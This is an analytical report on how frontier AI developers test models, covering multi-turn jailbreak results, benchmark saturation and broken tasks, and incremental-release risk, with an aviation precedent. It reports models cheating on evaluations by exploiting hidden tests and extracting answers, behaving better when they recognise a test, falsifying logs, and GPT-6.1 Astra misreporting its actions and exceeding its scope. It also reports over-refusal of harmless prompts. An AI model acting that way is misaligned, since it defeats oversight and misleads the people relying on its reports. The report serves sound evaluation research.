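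*RefusalBench*, a test of how models handle questions about biological research, shows how much it helps to also measure refusals of harmless prompts. Nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, but the share of harmless prompts they refused ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. On the dangerous prompts alone, a careful model and one that refuses almost everything would score about the same.

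Anthropic also objected to testing with single prompts, because people often get harmful information out of a model gradually. It gave the example of a user who presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a widowed relative. Each question can look harmless even when the whole conversation shows an intention to target vulnerable people. Anthropic has one AI model play the user and respond to what the tested model writes. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

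Cisco, which sells security products, had compared the two methods earlier in 2026 on 15 models from five companies. It used roughly 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 conversations with nearly 7,000 attacker messages, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). For more than half of the models, the success rate of attacks differed by at least 15 percentage points between the two methods. Cisco reported that the rate rose from 2.74% with single prompts to 24.68% in conversations for GPT-5.4, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest rate of all the models in conversations, at 7.89%.

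Part of the increase comes from giving the attacker more chances. Anthropic's Claude models failed on 2.19% to 3.64% of single prompts. If each of five replies independently had that chance of failing, between 10% and 17% of conversations would contain a failure. Cisco measured 11.16% to 16.20%, so the extra chances are enough to explain the Claude results. The same calculation gives about 13% for GPT-5.4, roughly half of what Cisco found, which suggests that its replies became less safe as the conversation went on. In both cases, the single-prompt failure rate understates how often an attacker succeeds over a conversation.

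None of this is a reason to go back to human testers. Software can simulate a conversation about as easily as it can send a prompt, and Anthropic recommends this. But the paper also recommends work that software can't do. Psychologists, biologists or political scientists should help decide what a harmful reply looks like, and human experts should check the AI judges. Better tests would therefore increase both a and h in the formula.

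Safety precautions can also slow testing. Anthropic wrote that, after incidents of its own, it had temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access. It now uses real-time monitoring for the web-search tests that still need a connection.

### From faster tests to equal assurance

A developer that argues "our tests run faster, so we can test for less time and be just as safe" is leaving out a premise, which is that the faster tests detect as much. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, makes this point about tests for misalignment: a clean result should reassure people only if the tests reliably detect the problem when it is there. The probability that a model has a problem after passing is

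P = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

where p is the probability before testing and r is the share of problem cases that the tests detect. The formula assumes that the tests never raise a false alarm.

If p is 10%, a clean result lowers the probability of a problem to about 1% when the tests detect nine problems in ten (r = 0.9), but only to about 5% when they detect half (r = 0.5). The formula doesn't include the length of the tests, so an automated suite that takes a day gives as much assurance as a six-month programme if r is the same for both. In that case, the maturing-pipeline account is right. If r has fallen from 0.9 to 0.5, the remaining risk is about five times as high.

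Developers can estimate r for known failures by planting them or by testing older models that had them, but it is much harder to estimate for failures that nobody has seen. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results mean much outside the settings in which researchers tested the model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that each step from a model to a whole system, and then to several systems working together, brings in more sources of variation. These limits also apply to human testers, since even an expert who has watched a model for weeks sees only some of its behaviour. The companies therefore only need to show that automated tests are no worse than the human testing they replaced.

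*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests asking what a test measured and which claims the result supports. An automated suite usually measures a proxy for a dangerous ability. A low score shows only that the model did badly on the proxy, and it takes in-depth testing to support the claim that the model lacks the ability itself.

### How often deep dives happen

OpenAI's framework calls deep dives "periodic" in its rationale for the new approach, but the sections that set out the procedure give no interval. Those sections require the automated suite for every covered model. A deep dive is one of several steps the Safety Advisory Group can recommend, and is meant for cases where the group needs more evidence. If a model's scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model doesn't have High capability and recommend no further action.

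This leaves a gap in the argument for automation. A suite that no longer measures the right thing may produce low scores, and the group would be least likely to ask for a deep dive when scores are low. A fixed schedule, such as one deep dive for each test every six months, would avoid the problem because it wouldn't depend on the scores.

Published testing periods show that slower studies accompany many releases. OpenAI counts assessments by independent evaluators among its possible deep dives, so METR's three weeks with GPT-5 and SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 might qualify. But METR studies what models can do on their own, and its work on GPT-5 wouldn't show whether OpenAI's biology questions still measured the right thing. A count of outside studies per release may therefore overstate how well the deep dives are keeping up, which has to be judged test by test.

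Anthropic's record suggests that expert work can keep pace with frequent releases. The comparison between Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 implies that specialists did a similar exercise for both, although the models came out only weeks apart. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that METR also reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the year to October 2026. If one developer can do this, a short release cycle isn't a good reason for another to stop doing in-depth expert work.

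An outsider would need to know when experts last checked each automated test and which model they used. The model may matter more than the date. OpenAI has since acknowledged that, as models become more capable, evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. A deep dive from six months ago could still be useful if the models have barely changed, but could already be out of date if a new generation has arrived.

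## How reused tests lose their value

Reusing test scenarios shortens safety testing without weakening it only if the scenarios reveal as much about a new model as they did about its predecessor. In 2026, several widely used tests began to reveal less about new models than they had about earlier ones.

### What carries over

The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it through the tasks, works for many models with small adjustments. In January, METR (2026) changed the infrastructure behind its software tasks and attributed only a small share of the shift in its results to that change.

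Threat models, which describe how a model could cause a particular harm, can also be reused across releases. METR had concluded from its GPT-5 evaluation that incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks through automated AI research or "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and runs outside human control. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR kept those threat models and checked whether OpenAI had changed anything important to them, such as the architecture or the training incentives. It worked on that model for two weeks, compared with three for GPT-5.

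Reuse also keeps scores comparable, because successive models face the same tasks and the same grader.

### Tasks that have become too easy

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, runs the model six times on each one, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

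p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

To estimate a model's time horizon, h, METR needs tasks that the model fails. If k is 1, a model with a 60-hour horizon would fail an eight-hour task about 12% of the time, and a model with a 200-hour horizon would fail it about 4% of the time. METR has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If each took exactly eight hours, the 60-hour model would fail three or four of them and the 200-hour model about one. The outcome of two or three tasks would therefore determine whether METR reported a horizon of 60 or 200 hours.

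Longer tasks would separate the two models better, but only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and in March METR (2026) noted that none takes over 30. Running the same tasks more times wouldn't help much either, because repeated attempts mostly give the same result. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

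METR first saw the problem in its error bars. In January, METR (2026) wrote that these had usually been about a factor of two in each direction but were wider for models like Claude Opus 4.5 because the test suite was beginning to saturate. Models were passing too many tasks for the scores to bound their ability. By March, choosing a different reasonable curve could lower a recent model's horizon by as much as 35%. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

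The remedy is to add harder tasks and have people time them. METR had done this in January, when it enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The notice about unreliable measurements came just over three months later. Each repair also takes more work than the last. If three people time each of 20 new tasks, they need 120 hours in total for two-hour tasks and 2,400 for 40-hour tasks. METR can use experts' estimates instead, which take less work but are less reliable than timing people.

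A developer can at least tell when a test is saturated, because its model passes almost everything. The developer then knows that the test can't rule out a dangerous ability, and can apply stronger safeguards as a precaution.

### Faulty tasks

Faults in the tasks themselves are harder to see. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems from open-source projects. OpenAI made it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier set and removing the faulty ones. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible for the slowdown.

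OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that followed. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Most often, the grading code required a detail the problem statement never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name, so it rejected correct solutions.

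Those 82 or so faulty problems make up about 16% of the set and had been there since 2024. As models improved, the faulty problems could account for a larger share of their failures. A model that solves 150 of the 500 problems has 350 failures, and the faulty problems can explain at most 23% of them. A model that solves 400 has 100 failures, and the faulty problems may explain up to 82% of them.

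Models had also seen some of the answers. The problems and their fixes were public, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce parts of them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this for one problem when given only its ID number. Such leaks tend to get worse with reuse, because each new model trains on more recent data in which people have discussed the test.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, also adopted SWE-Bench Pro for its public dashboard, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Pass rates on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation about five months after making it.

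If 30% of the tasks are broken and the best model passes 80.3%, at least a tenth of the benchmark must consist of broken tasks which that model passes. Some of the grading code accepted incomplete fixes, which raised scores, and some rejected correct work, which lowered them, so subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct the results. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

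The second audit shows how much of the work of repairing a benchmark can now be automated. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect, and AI agents supervised by a researcher classed 200 of them as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken. The biggest disagreement was over loose grading code, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. The engineers didn't review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of broken tasks may be higher.

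OpenAI argues that faults have recently become easier to find because models can now inspect tasks in depth. This supports the view that evaluation pipelines are maturing. But OpenAI carefully reviewed SWE-bench Verified when creating it, and still needed a new round of human work less than two years later.

Neither benchmark tests for harm directly, but OpenAI uses coding ability to judge how close its models are to speeding up AI research. For that purpose, overly strict grading is the more dangerous fault because it makes a model look less capable than it is.

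### Cheating on the test

A sound task can still produce a misleading score if the model finds a way around it. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated on the same harness.

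The time horizon then depended on what METR did with the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting the runs as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved the tasks honestly, which METR doesn't know. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, but it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, so its own suite contributed little to the conclusion.

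METR needs people as well as software to find cheating. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff look for more by hand, and several reviewers then check the flagged runs and settle the scores. METR says its roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because of broken infrastructure and faulty tasks. To prevent the same cheating next time, someone has to close the loophole or change the wording of the instructions, which METR believes can also affect how often a model cheats.

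How much of this work a test needs depends on the model. Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI security, measured how often models exploited the scoring in 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* (2026).

METR wrote that if later models showed far fewer of these behaviours, it might worry that they had learned to evade detection. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides some early evidence for this. When peralice added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to Claude Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one artificial environment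 and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. In March 2026, OpenAI tracked it during part of o3's training, before the model had any safety training. On tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), the share of samples in which o3's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This stage of training included no alignment tests. On tests of ability, the rate stayed at zero. Reasoning about graders and rewards in general became more common on both kinds of test.

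A model can look safer than it is when it suspects it is being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo Research's Marius Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which researchers removed a model's reasoning about being in a test. The model then behaved covertly more often, so it had apparently behaved better partly because it suspected a test.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real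 ones.

Hsu and Arnesen think that the models' guesses about the test's purpose explain much of the gap. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought they should resist malicious instructions succeeded 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they treated a genuine warning as an attack. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved its results strongly in opposite directions. The sample is small and the test cases only approximately match real ones. Even so, a developer can't assume that a model always scores higher when it knows it is being tested, and so can't correct for this by lowering every score.

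Newer models more often notice that they are being tested. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objected that Anthropic had barely estimated how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's percentages aren't comparable with OpenAI's, which are based on what models wrote in their reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reported that Neo Research had found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

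Evaluators usually find out that a model has recognised a test by reading its reasoning, but that may stop working. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, a model could falsify logs to avoid a penalty. Between the end of the training stage that OpenAI studied and o3's release, reasoning about oversight or rewards fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model had become better behaved or had stopped writing down its suspicions. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's risk report also acknowledged that models may recognise tests more often than its methods detect. Comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use avoids this difficulty, but is possible only after people have started using the model.

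People repair these tests by making them more realistic. Scale AI's staff needed several rounds of rewriting before Claude Opus 4 stopped mentioning a test. OpenAI has built scenarios from real incidents and found that models that improved on them also behaved more safely in use. It also has new models continue anonymised real conversations while another model imitates the responses of software tools, though mistakes in the imitation can still reveal that it is a test. On 3 December 2026, OpenAI warned that an environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

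An old test can keep some of its value. OpenAI noted that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. The test could therefore still show whether a new model was worse than the last one, even though it poorly estimated how often either would ignore a warning.

### How much time reuse saves

Testing a new model with an old suite takes roughly

r + d × B

days of work, where r is the time to run the tests and interpret the results, B is the time it took to build the suite, and d is the share of the suite that needs replacing. Suppose r is 5 and B is 120. If the new model makes 5% of the suite useless, testing takes 11 days, which is a large saving over the 125 days it would take with a new suite. If it makes half of the suite useless, testing takes 65 days. A developer that skips the upkeep can finish in 5 days in both cases, and its published testing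 time won't reveal the difference.

Developers can write harder tasks and audit old ones at any time, and a company that does this continuously can test each model quickly without cutting corners. But testers have to run a new model to find out how it cheats, and read its reasoning to find out which scenarios it recognises. METR's process usually takes one to two weeks, and it had GPT-4.5 for 7 days.

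Upkeep also has to match the model, and a version number is a poor guide to how much upkeep will be needed. In peralice's experiment, the benchmark line barely affected Claude Fable 5.1 but cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate by about four-fifths.

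## Small capability steps between releases

The second premise of the maturing-pipeline account is that if a new model differs little from one that testers have already examined, they need only check what has changed. METR took roughly this approach with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The argument depends on three assumptions. The step has to be small on the measures that matter for harm, not only on average. Safety properties, such as refusing dangerous requests and reporting honestly on finished work, have to carry over from the old model to the new one. Finally, somebody has to track the total change across releases, because many small steps can add up to a large one.

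For dangerous abilities, a developer can safely skip full testing as long as

L + e + (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) < T

where L is the ability measured at the last full test, e is an allowance for ability that the testers failed to bring out, each s is the gain from one release since then, and T is the level at which a model needs stronger safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, complained that OpenAI had no such allowance. Its author thought that a company unwilling to delay releases would do better to keep a safety buffer than to rush every test before launch.

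### When full testing is due

OpenAI applies its framework to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold that its existing safeguards don't address. This includes every frontier model it releases to the public, but incremental updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". When OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses a model that is below the High threshold, the new version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its abilities have risen significantly. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

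OpenAI has to look for an unexpected capability increase to find one. General benchmarks, which developers run on almost every model, would reveal a broad jump but could easily miss a narrow one, such as a gain in practical virology.

Until 2026, Anthropic used numerical thresholds to decide when a model needed a comprehensive assessment. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy required one if the model was "notably more capable" than the last model comprehensively assessed. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The first version, from 2023, set the interval at three months.

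The third version, which took effect in February 2026, dropped both triggers. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it explains how the new model changes the analysis, but "significantly" has no numerical threshold.

Google DeepMind's rule changed in a similar way. In May 2024 the company aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. By 2025 it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that showed an exceptional increase in capability.

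There are fair reasons for dropping numerical thresholds. Effective compute is hard to estimate when much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, and a developer can plan a model to stay just under a fixed limit. But an outsider could in principle have caught Anthropic breaking the fourfold rule, while it is very hard to show that a company misjudged what counts as "significantly".

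The EU's Code of Practice is stricter about small steps. A signatory can skip independent outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which must have gone through the Code's full risk assessment or been on the market before the Code came out. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the signatory must know of no other change that could raise the risk. This exemption suits a smaller or cheaper version of an old model, but not a model that is slightly better than its predecessor.

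In December 2026, OpenAI proposed judging when a model reaches an agreed safety threshold partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The proposal does not set the threshold. Perplexity mostly reflects the first stage of training, so further reinforcement learning could change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing its perplexity much.

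### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025, one day before it published the updated framework, and published no system card for the model. A spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI also argued that the model brought no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound) or ways of interacting with it, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*.

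The decision was consistent with OpenAI's own rules. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to publish its findings with each frontier release, and GPT-4.1 wasn't one by its definition. There was also a reasonable argument that the model's abilities were safe. OpenAI released the more capable o3 two days later, and the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reported that o3 fell below the High threshold in all three tracked areas, so GPT-4.1 very probably did too.

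That argument covers only GPT-4.1's capabilities, and the model's safeguards may have been weaker. SplxAI, a company that sells red-teaming, found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse, CyberScoop reported. When GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT a month after its first release, VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported that it scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, below o3 and GPT-4o mini. It scored 0.96 on jailbreaks written by people.

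SplxAI had a commercial reason to find problems, and the 0.96 suggests that most ordinary attempts to get around the refusals would have failed. OpenAI may still have run the tests, but without a system card, people building products on GPT-4.1 couldn't see the results when they started using it.

### Step sizes on different measures

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. If each numbered version from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 counts as one release, OpenAI took seven steps averaging about 2.4 points. On this measure, the companies' description of their releases is accurate.

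By contrast, AI scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, rose sharply in 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, put the best AI score at 0.5% when it launched the puzzles in March. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness on 3 September. At its usual rate, the Epoch index would have risen by about six points in that time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% from a harness with features that OpenAI designed, so the size of the step also depended heavily on the software around the model.

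OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings are more relevant than these two measures, since neither measures harm and the two ARC-AGI-3 scores belong to models from different companies. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model it rated Critical, Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A High model can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical one can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened systems without human help.

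OpenAI's models went from one rating to the other in about seven months, during which the Epoch index normally gains about eight points. Their underlying ability may have changed more gradually. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out, so the February rating may have come early.

A small gain on a benchmark can also produce a large gain in harm. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 stages, and the model must succeed at each one on the first try. If it succeeds at each stage 90% of the time, it completes about 12% of attacks. At 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. If the success rate per stage rose from 90% to 99%, testers who measured single stages would see a gain of nine percentage points, while the chance of a completed attack would rise almost sevenfold.

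OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as more than a small step. On 7 August, after internal tests, it said it couldn't rule out Critical cyber abilities. In response, it expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's framework called for halting further development at the Critical level until the company had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but was still rewriting it on 18 August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

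### GPT-6.1 Astra

An update can also make a model's behaviour worse. GPT-6 Astra had set a high standard on a test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September, 25 days after GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers, it announced that it would not do so. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model had got worse in two ways, according to passages quoted by Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside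 tools and services when that might be unsafe.

In other respects GPT-6.1 Astra was better. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that it was more capable on complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before the work was done. In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and having it persist through difficulties. Training a model to persist may therefore also teach it to exceed its scope. When OpenAI cancelled the release, it hadn't established the cause and planned to investigate, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

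The decision supports the maturing-pipeline account because OpenAI's tests found the problem within weeks of the previous release and the company acted on the result. Sam Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business. A short testing period does not prove carelessness if quick tests can catch a model that is more capable but less honest.

The GPT-6.1 Astra case also supports the critics' view. Testers who had measured only the gain in ability, and had relied on GPT-6 Astra's results for honesty and scope, would have passed the new model. Developers have to rerun behavioural tests for every update, so small steps save little or no time on them, and any saving has to come from automation. A developer that cites small steps to justify skipping behavioural tests is cutting a corner, even if it sincerely believes that the new model is much like the old one.

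OpenAI cancelled the release only days after it paused training of its most capable models because of a security failure. It might have judged the same results differently at a calmer time. It is also unclear from the press coverage how long the tests took.

Comparisons between models also depend on how accurate the earlier results were. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI's evidence for GPT-6 Astra's good behaviour is weak, and its author couldn't rule out that the model was faking. If GPT-6 Astra behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, some of the measured gap between it and GPT-6.1 Astra would come from an error in the baseline.

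Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has its own sections on biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement abilities, and one on "Blocker Deception", so OpenAI didn't just reuse GPT-6 Astra's results for this update. For GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the family, OpenAI published an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card, which its *Safety* page lists under 26 October.

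### Ten steps below the trigger

Suppose a developer must run full testing when effective compute increases fourfold. It then releases ten models, each with 1.3 times the effective compute of the one before. If the developer compares each model only with its predecessor, no release comes near that threshold. But the tenth model has about 13.8 times (1.3^10) the effective compute of the model that came before the first.

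Anthropic's earlier policy avoided this problem by measuring from the last model that had a comprehensive assessment. Under that rule, the fifth release is at 3.7 times the baseline and the sixth at 4.8, so the sixth gets a full test. The sixth then becomes the new baseline, and the tenth release is at 2.9 times that. With monthly releases, the six-month limit would have required a test at about the same point, even if the developer had misjudged the compute. The developer does one full test in ten releases, but it needs enough of a margin below the danger level to cover an untested increase of 3.7 times.

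Aviation regulators face the same problem when a manufacturer keeps modifying an approved aircraft, and they also consider the accumulated changes under their rule for changed designs.

OpenAI's rule doesn't require adding up small changes in the same way, because it depends on whether a model could reach a fixed threshold. The tenth model in a series would need full testing if it could plausibly reach that threshold, however little it differed from the ninth. But OpenAI would need a recent measurement to judge this. If it had exempted the first nine as modest updates, its last full results would predate all of them.

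Bad behaviour can build up in the same way. Suppose a model deceives its user in 1% of test conversations, and each of ten updates raises that rate by one percentage point. In 300 conversations, testers would expect 3 deceptions from the original model, 6 from the first update and 33 from the tenth. Chance could easily explain a difference of three between one model and the next, so each update would look about as honest as the one before it. Comparing the tenth update with the original would reveal the increase, because a rise from 3 to 33 couldn't plausibly be due to chance.

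OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on GPT-6 Astra, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. This catches old weaknesses that have returned. To catch slow drift, a developer also has to keep an old model's results as a fixed baseline and compare every update with them. This takes almost no extra time, since software can make the comparison using results the developer already has.

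## The Boeing 737 MAX as a precedent for incremental approval

Aircraft manufacturers were building new models as modifications of old ones long before AI developers did, and regulators have rules for approving them. The method usually works. Its best-known failure is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice in less than five months, killing 346 people. Boeing and its regulator spent nearly five years on the certification, so the case is not an example of short testing.

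### How regulators approve a modified aircraft

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues it once the manufacturer has shown that the design meets the safety rules. A manufacturer that later modifies the design can apply for an amended type certificate for the modified aircraft, known as a derivative. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to repeat a "substantially complete investigation".

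The changed product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, specifies what the manufacturer of a derivative must prove. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, published in June 2000, explained that manufacturers were making fewer wholly new designs and more products with several changes to approved ones. OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2025 for redesigning its tests. In a 2013 notice with the same title, the FAA added that small approved changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original products, the same problem as with the ten small releases.

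Under the rule, the manufacturer must show that "the change and areas affected by the change" meet the safety requirements in force when it applies for approval. The eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* allows older requirements if the change isn't significant, if it doesn't affect the component in question, or if meeting the newer requirement would be impractical or add little safety. When the FAA decides whether a change is significant, it must also consider all relevant earlier changes. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

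Reviewing only what changed is usually sensible. Suppose an aircraft has 1,000 components and a modification affects 50 of them. The other 950 have already passed a review and may have flown for years, so engineers will probably find more problems by studying the 50 closely than by reviewing all 1,000 again. The chair of an international panel that reviewed the MAX said that airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. That figure combines new designs and derivatives, but such a low rate would be unlikely if derivative certification were generally unsafe.

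This reasoning requires engineers to know which components the change affects. If they wrongly leave one out, nobody reviews it, however long the review lasts.

### MCAS and the two crashes

Boeing applied for certification of the first MAX on 30 June 2012, and the FAA granted it on 8 March 2017. The FAA had first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the 737's 12th derivative model, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Boeing was responding to a new Airbus. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recounts that modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft and spared airlines costly simulator training for their pilots.

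The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which affected how it handled. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing developed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. MCAS was software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It did this when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, became too large. MCAS relied on a single sensor for that angle, so a wrong reading could make it push the nose down in normal flight.

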